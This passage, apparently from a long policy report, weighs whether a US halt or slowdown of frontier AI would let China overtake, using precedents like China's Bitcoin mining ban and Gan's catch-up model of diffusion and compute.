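The machines were also easy to move, and Chinese miners already moved them every year. During the rainy season of 2020, when hydropower was cheap, Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 15% to 61%, while Xinjiang's fell from 55% to 10%. After the ban, trucks full of processors crossed into Kazakhstan, where owners looking for space flooded established miners with calls, according to *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan* (2023).

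Some of the recovery in Bitcoin mining came from miners who evaded China's ban rather than moving abroad. China's reported share jumped from nothing to 22% in September 2021. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance doubts that anyone could have built so many hidden sites in a month. It thinks it more likely that many miners had quickly resumed in secret, using foreign proxy servers to hide their location. Secret mining in China evidently continues. On Philpot's figures, the country's hashrate in mid-2026 was nearly three times Cambridge's estimate for January 2022, though newer machines make many more guesses with the same electricity.

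Kazakhstan welcomed miners only briefly. Power cuts began within months, the government raised taxes on miners and pursued unregistered ones, and by 2026 the country had dropped out of the top ten mining countries. Most of the mining that moved abroad in 2021 therefore needed a more permanent location, mainly the United States, which had plenty of power and capital.

Where miners move also affects how well the ban achieves its aim. Ibañez and colleagues cite a forecast, made before the Chinese ban, that emissions would fall by 0.2% if miners spread out in proportion to existing mining, but rise by 4.4% if they went wherever moving was most profitable.

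### American money for embryonic stem cells

Human embryonic stem cells can turn into any kind of cell in the body. Researchers first isolated them in 1998, using a process that destroyed embryos. In August 2001 President George W. Bush restricted federal funding to research on cell lines that already existed, and the restriction lasted until March 2009. Researchers could still create new lines with private or state money.

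*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) estimated the rule's effect on American research. The researchers took the field's founding papers from a 2001 government report and traced every later paper that cited them, by country. For comparison, they mainly used papers on RNA interference, a way of silencing genes that was discovered at about the same time and wasn't affected by the rule. If American scientists fell behind the rest of the world on stem cells but not on RNA interference, the rule was the likely cause.

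"Growing Stem Cells" found that American research output on human embryonic stem cells was 35% to 40% below the expected level after the United States restricted federal funding in 2001. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and output recovered between 2004 and 2007. Scientists at elite universities accounted for nearly all of the recovery, apparently because they could find other funding. The decline was also smaller among Americans who worked with foreign colleagues.

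Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), however, concluded in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* that the rule had no significant aggregate effect. They counted 1,847 papers on embryonic stem cells and found that American scientists contributed about as much to the field as to similar ones.

The two findings can be reconciled, because both studies describe an early lag followed by a recovery. They differ mainly in how much the lag affects their results. Only 42 of the papers that Vakili and colleagues counted appeared in the field's first five years, which include the period when Furman and colleagues found the shortfall. A large drop among so few papers would hardly change the total for the whole decade.

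Neither measured the effect on world output. If America would otherwise have done a third of the world's research, a shortfall of 35% to 40% in its share would have reduced world output by 12% to 13% for two or three years. The actual fall was probably smaller, because foreign scientists did more. In a later study, interviewees in China, India and Brazil said that American reluctance had given their countries a real chance in the field. American states also helped by funding research, with $250 million in 2007 alone, and the work became concentrated in the states that funded it, above all California.

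The countries that restricted the research itself, not just one source of funding for it, fared much worse. Vakili and colleagues put Germany, France, Japan, Italy and six others in this group. They compared the group's share of papers with that of 34 countries with more flexible rules.

| Share of papers | Embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells | RNA interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
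| Flexible countries | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| Constrained countries | 11% | 28% | 25% |

The constrained countries' share of the world's embryonic stem-cell research was less than half what one would expect from their record in the other two fields. Their scientists had the money and the skill, and could have moved or found partners abroad, but mostly worked on something else. The table gives only shares, so it can't show how much of the missing work moved to the flexible countries and how much never happened.

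In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka, working in Japan, found a way to turn adult mouse cells into something very like embryonic stem cells, and the following year two teams did it with human cells. Scientists could then do much of the same research without destroying embryos. It's hard to say how much the restrictions on embryonic stem cell research contributed to this, but they gave researchers a reason to look for an alternative.

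### Genetically modified crops in Europe

The European Union has restricted genetically modified crops without banning them. Each crop needs approval before farmers can grow it, and governments have rarely agreed to give it. Between 1998 and 2004 the Union approved no new genetically modified crops. Since then, only one has been grown on any scale, an insect-resistant maize planted mostly in Spain.

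BASF, a German chemical company, waited more than a decade for permission to sell a potato that produced starch for industry, and received it in 2010. In January 2012 it gave up on the European market, blaming a lack of acceptance among European consumers, farmers and politicians. It moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business from Limburgerhof in Germany to North Carolina, closed two other European sites and cut about 140 European jobs. The Swiss company Syngenta had moved its biotechnology research from Britain to North Carolina in 2004.

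Regulation did cause these companies to leave, but the moves were slow and incomplete. BASF left 14 years after the approvals first stopped, and kept research sites in Ghent and Berlin. It also abandoned the crops it had designed only for Europe, including its starch potatoes and a blight-resistant potato. It did not move that work abroad because American farmers had little use for it.

Europe's refusal had no visible effect on the area planted with genetically modified crops worldwide. That area rose from under 2 million hectares in 1996 to about 170 million in 2012. Most of it was in North and South America, and less than 0.1% was in the European Union, which imported large amounts of modified soya from the Americas for animal feed. The area would presumably have been larger if European farmers had planted these crops too, but nobody can say by how much.

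Europe's rules also held back some work elsewhere. In 2004 the American company Monsanto shelved a wheat that tolerated its weedkiller, partly because North American farmers feared losing customers in Europe and Japan. Zambia refused genetically modified maize as food aid during a food shortage in 2002, partly because of worries about future exports to Europe. A large market's laws can thus discourage a technology in other countries if producers there want to sell to that market. The objection about China is incomplete because it covers only the cases where work elsewhere stays the same or increases.

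### Editing the human germline

Heritable genome editing changes an embryo's DNA, so that the child and any descendants carry the change. The main tool, CRISPR, has been widely known since 2012. The materials are cheap, and a fertility clinic with a competent molecular biologist could attempt it. If a shortage of equipment and knowledge were the only obstacle, hundreds of clinics would have tried by now.

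As far as anyone knows, only one scientist has created babies from edited embryos. In November 2018 He Jiankui announced in Hong Kong that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV, and a third child was born later. Scientists around the world, many of them Chinese, condemned him. A court in Shenzhen found that he had used forged ethics documents and sentenced him to three years in prison, and China then made implanting edited embryos a crime. Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, said in 2019 that he would edit embryos too. Russia's health ministry called this premature, and he has not announced any births.

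By 2020, about 75 countries prohibited heritable human genome editing and none expressly allowed it, although no worldwide treaty required this. Since 2015, the US Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for it. This case shows that governments can reach similar rules separately and that rivals don't necessarily rush to do what others refuse, though it isn't an example of one country restricting a technology while others carried on.

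The rules were not the only reason clinics held back from editing embryos. Editing can cause unintended changes or alter only some of an embryo's cells, and nobody can undo the result. Most couples with an inherited disease can already have a healthy child by testing embryos and choosing an unaffected one. Editing would therefore have earned a clinic little profit while putting its reputation at enormous risk.

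Willingness to edit human embryos could still grow. In 2025 an American start-up, Preventive, raised about $30 million to research it from backers including Sam Altman. The company reportedly considered working in the United Arab Emirates, though it said it would not try to create a child unless the method proved safe.

### Have societies often held back valuable technologies?

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts argues that people have developed or used some technologies far more slowly than they could have, because of concerns about safety or ethics. Grace was writing in December 2022, when many people who worried about AI dismissed the idea of slowing it down as hopeless or extreme. Grace's examples include nuclear power, geoengineering, human cloning, genetically modified food and several kinds of medical research. For example, American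 regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

Grace also points out that economic pressure is often weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial infections were still killing huge numbers of people. Very different countries have also often adopted similar cautious rules, which she takes as evidence against treating every technology as a contest between nations.

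Grace's list is good evidence against the claim that restraint never happens. It is weaker evidence that restraint would work for AI, because she chose cases where somebody had held back, so the list can't show how often attempts fail. She also relied on her own guesses about what the technologies were worth.

Her colleagues later examined three cases more closely: geoengineering, nuclear power, and medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* reports that hundreds of billions or even trillions of dollars were at stake, but often no single company or government could have collected much of it. Cooling the planet, for example, would benefit almost everyone, so nobody has a strong incentive to pay for it. AI Impacts considers this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show people giving up a technology they had a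 strong incentive to pursue. AI companies, by contrast, sell what they make and keep the revenue.

AI Impacts has other doubts about applying these cases to AI. Norms are usually local, so France built nuclear power stations while Italy banned them. Scientists kept geoengineering research small partly by treating the subject as taboo from the beginning. It is too late to do that with AI because many people have already built careers on it. Regulators can spot a reactor under construction more easily than they can tell whether a data centre is training a frontier model or updating a search engine.

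But a restriction may not have to be universal to work. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that countries that flout international norms rarely attract innovators, who need capital, educated people and reliable laws. Copying an existing technology is much easier than inventing one. By this reasoning, a restriction has a better chance of preventing a new technology than of stopping an existing one from spreading. The pattern is at most a tendency, because the Emirates and Singapore have lax rules in some areas and still offer capital and reliable courts.

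### Are most technologies races?

Scott Alexander also challenged the objection in his Astral Codex Ten post *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, using the "races" for electricity, cars and computers as examples. Thomas Edison, Henry Ford and Bill Gates became rich, but the balance of power between countries hardly changed, and every developed country soon had all three technologies. If AI is similar, a country two years behind will have slightly worse AI for two years, and it can copy or steal what it lacks.

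Alexander makes an exception for nuclear weapons, because a country either has them or doesn't. AI would be similar if it could improve itself so fast that a lead of a few months became decisive. But he thinks anyone who expects this should be terrified of losing control of the AI, since nobody would have time to correct its mistakes. He accuses his opponents of inconsistency, because they treat AI as an ordinary technology when discussing safety but as a decisive one when discussing China.

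A reader of Astral Codex Ten replied that all three technologies had been races. America's advantage in cars lasted from about 1900 until the 1960s, a period that included both world wars. In the second, the German army still depended heavily on horses while the Americans had trucks. Even if everyone catches up eventually, as Alexander claims, a country can lose a war before it does.

Other readers answered that Germany had few trucks because it had less industry and little oil, and that an earlier start in cars would not have changed this. A German, Karl Benz, had already built one of the first cars. Their explanation fits the wider record better, since the country with the most industry and capital usually gained the most from a new technology, whether or not it had invented it. On that view, the American advantage in chips and investment should matter more in the long run than the order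 in which countries reach a milestone.

Alexander's argument depends on AI being either a technology like electricity or one that takes off overnight, with nothing in between. In 2023 he was sceptical that AI would soon speed up its own development, because computing power often limited progress. AI has since begun to do so, though over months rather than overnight. A leader whose AI helps to build the next AI could extend its lead for several years without crossing a single decisive threshold. Ford's cars did not help him design better cars in this way. Still, Alexander is right that people who use this possibility to justify racing should take the dangers of such systems just as seriously.

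### What frontier AI has in common with the four cases

Bitcoin mining is the strongest precedent for the view that AI development would move abroad. Like mining machines, AI chips can be moved. Smugglers already carry them across borders, and countries with cheap power compete for data centres. The two industries also share sites, and Philpot reports that publicly listed mining companies have announced more than $70 billion of contracts for AI and similar computing.

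But a mining machine can work by itself with almost no staff, while a frontier training run needs tens of thousands of connected chips and people who know how to keep them working. No government tried to stop mining machines from reaching Kazakhstan, whereas Washington and its allies already restrict AI chips. AI developers who carry on also don't automatically earn more when others stop. They might win customers who want the newest model, but the halted companies would keep selling their existing models.

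Like frontier AI development, stem-cell research is done by a small group of highly skilled people, many of whom would resent a restriction and have rich backers. It also shows that other countries may see a restriction as an opportunity and say so. But stem-cell research involved far less money. American states could replace a good part of the federal funding with $250 million a year, about half a percent of what OpenAI has committed to compute for 2026. The American rule also didn't restrict private research, and almost all frontier AI development is private. A halt would be much closer to the rules in Germany or France, where most of the expected research never appeared.

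Like BASF, frontier developers are international companies that can move their headquarters when they get frustrated with a regulator. But BASF moved closer to its customers, since American farmers already grew genetically modified crops on a huge scale. An AI company that left California would move away from most of its customers and investors. Europe also restricted what farmers could grow but left companies free to do research, so the case provides little evidence of how quickly companies would leave if a government banned the research itself.

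Heritable editing has the least in common with frontier AI as a business. Frontier development costs much more, is harder to hide and could be worth trillions of dollars, while editing is not very profitable. Scientists also agreed early on that nobody should edit embryos for reproduction yet, and AI researchers have no such agreement about frontier models. With both technologies, though, one person or company could do something that nobody can reverse. He Jiankui broke the rules once, and the harm was limited to three children and their families. AI Impacts warns that a single AI system might endanger the whole world. If so, a norm that worked as well as the one on embryo editing would not be enough.

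## Whether a follower would overtake a leader that stops or slows

Premise 6 requires China to reach transformative AI before the West resumes development and reaches it. The number of months by which Chinese models trail American ones can't settle whether it would. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues that the relevant gap is the one that would exist if the United States slowed down, which depends on how much of China's capability is home-grown.

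The most widely used estimates come from the AI Futures Project. Its *Why America Wins* expected China to be three to six months behind despite America's fivefold advantage in compute, because both countries divide their chips among many companies. In August 2026, its *How to pace the US frontier* put the raw lead at four to eight months but estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms. The one-year figure is a judgement, and the group offers no calculation for it.

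### How the gap closes after a halt

Gan built a model of the race around these estimates. In it, the follower advances in two ways. Its own research moves it forward by a each month, whatever the leader does. Diffusion also closes a fixed share δ of the gap G each month, so it helps a lot when the leader is far ahead and hardly at all when the two are nearly level. The follower's speed is therefore

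a + δG.

When the leader halts, the gap starts to shrink, diffusion shrinks with it, and the follower slows down. Only the δG part of its speed changes, and G shrinks at exactly the follower's speed, so that speed falls at the rate δ. It starts at a + δG and has fallen to a, own research alone, when the follower draws level. The time this takes is the catch-up time:

T* = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

Suppose China is six months behind and keeping pace. Its speed is then 1, measured in months of full-speed American work per month. For its catch-up time to be 12 months, diffusion has to close about 13% of the gap each month (δ ≈ 0.13), and China's own work has to add a speed of about 0.2 (a ≈ 0.2). About 80% of China's progress before the halt would then come from diffusion.

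| Months after the halt | Remaining gap (months of American progress) | China's speed (full American speed = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.45 |
| 9 | 0.7 | 0.30 |
| 12 | 0 | 0.20 |

China covers the first half of the gap in less than four months and needs more than eight for the second half. After that it has nothing left to copy, and each further month's worth of progress at the American pace takes it about five months.

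This simple version holds the speed of China's own research constant, whereas in Gan's full model research accelerates as compute grows and as better AI helps with it. When the full model is fitted to the same six and 12 months, the follower closes 10.6% of the gap each month, and 81% of its progress at the start comes from diffusion.

Gan calculated the 80% share of Chinese progress attributed to diffusion backwards from two guesses by the AI Futures Project, so citing it as evidence that China would need a year to catch up is circular. With a catch-up time of 12 months, the share is 94% if the raw lead is four months and 58% if it is eight.

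It makes more sense to start from the share of progress that is diffusion, s, and work forwards. The formula then becomes

T* = raw lead × (−ln(1 − s)) / s

which gives these catch-up times in months:

| Share of progress that is diffusion | Raw lead of 4 months | 6 months | 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| 50% | 5.5 | 8.3 | 11.1 |
| 80% | 8.0 | 12.1 | 16.1 |
| 90% | 10.2 | 15.4 | 20.5 |

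Anthropic's forecast for 2028 implied that Chinese laboratories could manage 30% to 80% of the American pace without distillation or foreign chips. If so, diffusion supplies at most 70% of their progress, and a six-month lead would take them no more than about ten months to close. It could take longer, because under Anthropic's forecast Chinese laboratories could still read new American papers. But the lead may be shorter than six months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed models in early December. Even if diffusion supplied 80% of progress, a lead of that size would take only six months to close.

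### A follower with more compute

The follower in Gan's model is surprisingly weak. At the same level of capability, its own research runs at 13% of the leader's speed. Under Gan's rule that research speed scales with the square root of compute, a laboratory would need only 1.7% of the leader's compute to reach that speed. China has about a ninth of America's compute, which suggests 33% by the same rule. A leading Chinese laboratory has more than a quarter of its American counterpart's compute, which suggests 53%.

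The next table shows how much this matters. Gan reports the catch-up times in the first and last rows, and the other figures follow from his equations. Each row starts with a six-month lag. In the first three rows, the follower gets just enough diffusion to keep pace with the leader before the halt. In the last row, it gets none.

| Follower's compute | Speed of its own research (leader = 1) | Catch-up time | Longest halt after which the leader still finishes first |
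|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% of the leader's (Gan's main case) | 0.13 | 12 months | about 46 months |
| A ninth | 0.33 | about 8 months | about 29 months |
| Two-sevenths | 0.53 | about 7 months | about 19 months |
| Equal | 1.00 | 4.4 months | 4.4 months |

A follower with as much compute as the leader needs less than six months to cover six months of the leader's progress, because the follower has more chips now than the leader had when it did that work.

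Chinese laboratories may get less from their compute than the square-root rule suggests, because American companies started each recent era of language models, some ideas only show their value at large scale, and Huawei's software still causes problems. But estimating that their own research moves at 13% of the American speed is pessimistic, given that they invented multi-head latent attention and GRPO. A catch-up time of seven to ten months fits the evidence better than a year.

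Closing the channels of diffusion would lengthen the catch-up time, though not by much if the United States did so on the day of the halt. In Gan's full model, the catch-up time is 12 months. Halving diffusion raises it to 14.9, and slowing the follower's own research by a quarter, as tighter chip controls might do, raises it to 13.5 instead. Acting earlier helps more because the lead has time to grow. In the simple version, if the leader halved diffusion and then continued at full speed for a year before halting, the follower would need about 21 months from the halt to catch up, compared with 16 if the leader did both on the same day. This favours Amodei's order of events, in which the government cracks down on distillation and chip smuggling before it uses up much of the lead.

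A follower might also hesitate before trying to overtake, since Beijing has not made AGI a national project. In Gan's model, a follower that starts immediately catches up in 12 months. One that waits a year first needs only 8.6 months, because it has accumulated more compute, and so draws level in month 21. If Beijing hesitated, the leader would therefore gain time, but less than a month for each month of waiting.

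### A three-year halt

Gan also works out what would happen if the leader halted for 36 months while the follower carried on. The leader stops when it reaches what the AI Futures Project calls the Automated Coder, an AI that can do all of the programming in AI development. The comparison ends at top-expert-dominating AI, which surpasses the best human experts in virtually every kind of intellectual work. This isn't quite transformative AI, since the economy may take time to change, but it would probably do so soon afterwards.

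The follower passes the frozen American frontier in month 12. It then slows down because it has nothing left to copy, and by month 36 it has made only about as much new progress as the leader would have made in its first ten months at full speed. The leader then restarts, regains the lead within about two months and finishes in month 39.6. By Gan's equations, the follower would not have finished until about month 48.

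The leader needs only 3.6 months for a stretch that would have taken 18 without the halt, because Gan assumes that its compute keeps doubling every six months throughout. After three years it has 64 times as many chips, and by the square-root rule its research is eight times as fast. Companies that can't train better models would probably keep buying chips to serve customers, but a 64-fold increase is hard to believe because demand for existing models would have to grow enormously. If American compute stopped growing during the halt while China's continued, the leader would need the full 18 months after restarting and finish in month 54, about six months behind the follower. If American compute grew half as fast as Gan assumes, the leader would finish around month 45, just ahead.

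The result also depends on how little compute the follower has. With a ninth of the leader's compute, the follower would finish around month 34, before the leader had restarted.

Gan's finding that the leader can halt for three years and still finish first is fragile. A one-year halt is much safer. Even if China's own research ran at 53% of the American speed, the leader could halt for well over a year and still finish first, provided its compute kept growing. China would be ahead for part of that time, and whether that matters depends on what it could do with a temporary lead.

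### Slowing down without losing the lead

A leader that keeps moving is harder to overtake. If it advances at speed ν, the gap grows by ν each month and shrinks by a + δG, so it settles where the two are equal:

G = (ν − a) / δ

The leader keeps its lead as long as its speed, ν, is at least a, the speed of the follower's own research. It doesn't have to match the follower's total speed, which includes diffusion from the leader, because diffusion stops once the gap closes.

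In the example with a six-month lead, the leader needs only a fifth of full speed to avoid being overtaken, but its lead shrinks considerably at speeds well above that. At half speed, the lead settles at a little over two months of progress, and the leader could later halt for about seven months, rather than 12, before the follower caught up. At a quarter of full speed, the lead is about ten days, so a small mistake, a theft or an unexpectedly good Chinese model could put China ahead. Because slowing down shortens any later halt, a government can't plan to use all of the available time for both.

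Gan expresses the condition as the share of its compute that the leader uses for capability research. In his main case, the leader could cut this share from 50% to 0.85% and still finish just ahead of the follower, though it would take 47 months instead of 18. If it cut the share to 0.5%, the follower would overtake it after about 20 months.

This minimum is as sensitive to China's strength as the catch-up time is. The leader has to match the follower's research compute. If both sides normally put half of their compute into research, that takes 5.6% of the leader's total compute when the follower has a ninth as much compute as the leader, and 14% when it has two-sevenths as much.

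Those numbers overlap with the limits people are proposing. The AI Futures Project suggested in August that companies reserve 70% of their compute for customers and 25% for published safety research, which would leave 5% for capabilities. It expects some of the safety research to improve capabilities too, by about as much as another 5% of compute would. The total of 10% is above the minimum for a follower with a ninth of the compute but below the 14%. In November, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) used a cap of 15% as its main example, which is just above the 14%. The AI Futures Project would let American companies speed up again if China got close, so neither proposal commits the United States to being overtaken. But someone would have to notice in time, which could be hard because Chinese laboratories don't have to release their best models.

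When the leader slows down also matters. The AI Futures Project would like most of the extra time to come late, when AI is more dangerous and can also help more with safety research. But in Gan's model, a leader that does this alone lets the follower get closer. Under a cap on monthly risk, which slows the leader mainly in the late stages, the follower comes within 1.5 months of catching up, compared with 4.5 months if the leader spreads the delay over the whole period by keeping a steady 5% for capability research.

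Gan's scenario starts from a 75% chance of catastrophe if the leader develops AI at full speed, a figure that the AI Futures Project used as an example. If the follower races too, the total risk is 80%. The late cap lowers the risk from American AI considered alone but raises the total to 97%, because two dangerous programmes coexist for longer. A 12-month halt with continued safety research lowers the total to 29%. All three totals assume that whichever country finishes first ends the danger from the other. If the follower instead continues to the end of its own programme, the halt lowers the risk only from 99% to 94%. A halt that preserves the American lead is therefore worth much less if the United States can't make China's AI safer afterwards.

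### What testing requirements cost

Most AI safety laws require much less than a slowdown. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mainly require the largest companies to publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and tell the government if the models could. Scott Alexander estimated the cost of such requirements in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten.

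Alexander guessed that METR and Apollo Research, two non-profit evaluators, had budgets of $5 million and $15 million a year. He allowed $25 million for a company's testing because companies pay higher salaries. He expected GPT-6 to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion to train, so testing would be at most a thousandth of that. People at AI laboratories told him that staff time, complexity and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested 1% of the total. Alexander added another 1% for requirements that campaigners might seek later, such as outside audits and chips that report their location. If America could previously train a model ten times as large as China's best, the combined 2% would reduce that to 9.8 times.

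His training cost looks far too high. OpenAI committed about $50 billion to all of its compute for 2026. If half of that goes to research and a tenth of the research compute goes to final training runs, those runs cost about $2.5 billion. The $25 million for tests is then 1% of the training cost, and the insiders' higher figure is 10%. The share of all research compute is more relevant, because research determines how fast a company advances, and by that measure the two figures are 0.1% and 1%. Alexander's conclusion still holds, because even a 2% loss of compute causes a delay of only about five days when compute grows fourfold a year.

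He also argues that safety rules might increase the American lead. SB 53 makes companies report how they protect unreleased models from theft, and chips that report their location would be harder to smuggle. He thinks that a small catastrophe could provoke much heavier regulation than anything now proposed, so rules that make one less likely and cause little delay may speed up American AI overall. These benefits are speculative, but they wouldn't need to be large to outweigh a delay of a few days.

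Export policy matters far more. Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of how much compute America and China would add in 2026. America would add 31 times as much as China without smuggling, about ten times as much with smuggling at the usual rate, and only about twice as much with generous chip exports. He notes that some people who warn that safety rules will make America lose the race, including David Sacks, have also opposed chip controls.

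The 1% figure covers testing and disclosure, but not a halt or rules that make companies wait. Lifland projects that Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay top-expert-dominating AI by about three and a half to five months if it applied to every model improvement. That delay would use up much of a four-to-eight-month lead if China kept its pace, though China would also have to wait longer for new American models to copy.

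### Can the United States afford to pace?

Parrack argues that the US can slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China, because its real advantage is several years of compute rather than a few months of research. In a shorter version, *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* (Parrack, 2026), he credits the idea partly to Lennart Heim of RAND. Heim argued in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) that China could still train competitive models, since these take only a fraction of a country's chips, but would lack the economies of scale that let the US try more approaches and use AI more widely.

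Parrack gives four reasons to think that the United States can afford to pace:

- Pacing may cost little speed. OpenAI has lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a release it cancelled over safety concerns, and a steadier pace might have avoided some of this.
- It gives laboratories time to protect their models. A lead that China can steal overnight isn't worth much.
- American laboratories can match Chinese research with a fraction of their compute. They could even spend twice as much on research as China does, extend their lead and still have most of their chips left for safety, security and customers.
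- If the two countries' models became equally good, the United States could still run about nine times as many of them as workers, soldiers' assistants or defenders against hackers.

The first point is plausible but hard to measure, because a company that slows down also loses some months in which nothing would have gone wrong. The point about theft is stronger, but Gan's model can't capture it because the model's follower closes the gap a little each month, whereas stolen weights would close it at once. The AI Futures Project makes the same argument and adds that a laboratory that slows down while it improves its security could end up with a larger lead by the time AI becomes superhuman.

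The third reason counts only China's own research, but China also advances by diffusion. By the square-root rule, having twice China's research compute makes American research 1.4 times as fast as China's own. In Gan's simple model, a six-month lead would shrink to less than three weeks if China's own research runs at a fifth of full American speed, and to two and a half months if it runs at half. Either way the United States stays ahead, but its lead doesn't grow unless somebody first closes most of the channels through which China copies American work.

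Parrack's arithmetic on AI workers also assumes that the United States needs only one research programme. If China put half of its compute into research and the United States used the same amount, the United States would have 17 times as much left for everything else. If four American companies each matched China's research compute, the ratio would be 14. That advantage would still be very large, even if China's best model were a month or two ahead.

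He raises three objections to his own argument. One is that China might pool its compute while American companies kept theirs apart. On the AI Futures Project's assumptions, the leading American company would have perhaps 1.5 to two times as much compute as the Chinese project. It would have to put at least a quarter to a third of that compute into research to match China, so it could slow to about 70% or 80% of full speed but no further. The obvious answer is for the US government to pool American compute as well, or to let companies speed up once it sees China pooling its own. Pooling China's chips would take time, so the United States would probably have some warning.

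The export controls might also fail while the United States was slowing down. Anthropic describes a future in which Washington leaves the loopholes open and China uses American chips to catch up or overtake. If the United States had only twice as much compute as China, its research would be only 1.4 times as fast. This objection should worry supporters of pacing most, because it depends on political decisions that can change within weeks. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, places the likely outcome for American controls somewhere between a deal with China and firm enforcement. But the United States can also choose to keep the advantage Parrack describes. A pacing law could include the chip controls and lift its limits on companies if the controls lapse.

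Parrack's last objection is that the United States might lose its lead by accident. If compute is the country's real advantage, it should be able to speed up and regain the lead, as the leader does in Gan's three-year halt. People who oppose any slowdown often deny that the country could recover this way.

### A lead that can't be regained

Thiessen (2026), in *The AI danger that matters most?*, a column for the Washington Post, argues that a country that falls behind in self-improving AI can't catch up, because its rival uses better AI to build still better AI and so keeps moving faster. Thiessen contrasts this with the Cold War, when a country that fell behind in missiles could catch up by building more. The column quotes Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril, who warns that a lead lost in this way is "never recoverable". Brose's company sells AI weapons, but that doesn't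 refute the argument. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the Biden administration restricted chip exports partly because of a similar belief, that the first country to reach AGI would dominate irreversibly.

Thiessen is right that better AI speeds up research, but more compute does too. A country with worse AI can therefore still do research faster if it has enough compute. By the square-root rule, a country with nine times the compute does research three times as fast with equally good AI. It would regain ground on a rival that had overtaken it unless the rival's AI made research more than three times as productive as its own did. If research becomes ten times as productive between the Automated Coder and top-expert-dominating AI, as Gan assumes, the rival would have to be almost half of that distance ahead to progress faster. With the 3.5-to-one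 compute ratio between individual laboratories, it would have to be only a little over a quarter of the distance ahead. So a lead can become self-sustaining, but a follower with much less compute would first have to get far ahead.

Compute will matter more as AI automates research, which makes it harder for a country with few chips to hold a lead. It also means that Brose's warning applies more strongly to China, which is behind in both models and chips. If leads in self-improving AI can't be regained, China has little chance of overtaking an American programme that slows down but stays ahead.

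Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues more broadly that no lead is irrecoverable. It says that no finish line makes the first country all-powerful and that competitors will replicate any advance, and it notes that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. An overtaken American laboratory could also learn a good deal from China's published methods and downloadable models. Gan's model leaves this out, so the leader has to recover on its own. But the nuclear comparison has limits, because a bomb can't help design its successor, as AI could, and four years is a very long time at AI's current pace.

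The argument is strongest if a country can use a temporary lead to stop its rival. An AI that was much better at hacking could damage data centres, steal research or cut off power to American laboratories, which would make having more chips less useful. In Gan's scenario of a three-year halt, the follower is ahead for about 26 months, and the leader still finishes first only because the follower never uses that time to interfere with the restart.

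## How a national restriction would change the date at which anyone arrives

A country that overtakes a halted leader still has to do the remaining work to reach transformative AI, without a leader to copy. The global delay is how much later transformative AI first arrives anywhere because of the restriction. This delay can last for years even if the restricted country loses its lead within months.

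Many estimates of the time a restriction would gain measure how long the United States could pause before another country caught up. Scher and colleagues write that an American pause might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company catches up, and the AI Futures Project thinks domestic pacing can gain a year or so at most. These figures are useful to a government that will resume work as soon as its lead is gone. They leave out the time China would still need to build transformative AI after catching up, which matters to people who want it to arrive later, whoever builds it.

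### A follower on its own

Suppose the West would reach transformative AI in 24 months without a restriction, and China is six months of work behind. If the West stops for good, China has 30 months of work left at the Western pace. If China's own research is that fast, it arrives in month 30, and the global delay is six months. At half that pace, it arrives in month 60, a delay of three years. At 0.13 of that pace, the figure in Gan's main case, it arrives in about month 230, a delay of about 17 years. China comes first in all three cases.

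These dates assume constant speeds and nothing to copy. The table relaxes both assumptions and gives the month in which China arrives.

| China's own pace (West at full speed = 1) | Nothing to copy | Copies existing Western work | Copies, and compute grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 56 | 35 |
| 0.13 | 230 | about 200 | 56 |

Copying the leader changes the arrival date little because it speeds up only the first six months' worth of work. Under the catch-up formula in Gan's simple model, a follower working at half the leader's pace catches up in about eight months instead of 12, then needs another 48 months to do the remaining work.

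Growing compute matters far more. If compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, the square-root rule makes research capacity double every year. Without copying, China's arrival month T then satisfies

p × (2^(T/12) − 1) = 2^(24/12) − 2^(−6/12) ≈ 3.29

where p is China's pace relative to the West's. The right-hand side is the research the West would have done between six months ago and month 24, and the left-hand side is what China has done by month T. Copying takes off up to another month.

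China would probably be slower than the last column shows. In the slowest case, its compute would have to grow more than 600-fold in under five years. If China's compute only doubled each year, the half-pace follower would arrive around month 50 instead of 35, and the delay would be 26 months instead of 11. Chip controls can therefore add more than a year to the delay even if they don't stop China from arriving first.

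AI that helps with research brings every arrival date forward. Suppose the 24-month forecast ignored this help, and AI then made research three times as fast on average. At constant compute, the West would need 8 months and a half-pace follower would need 20 months, so the delay would shrink from 36 months to 12. If the forecast already included the help, the delay would stay at 36 months, provided the West and the follower got the same boost at the same level of capability.

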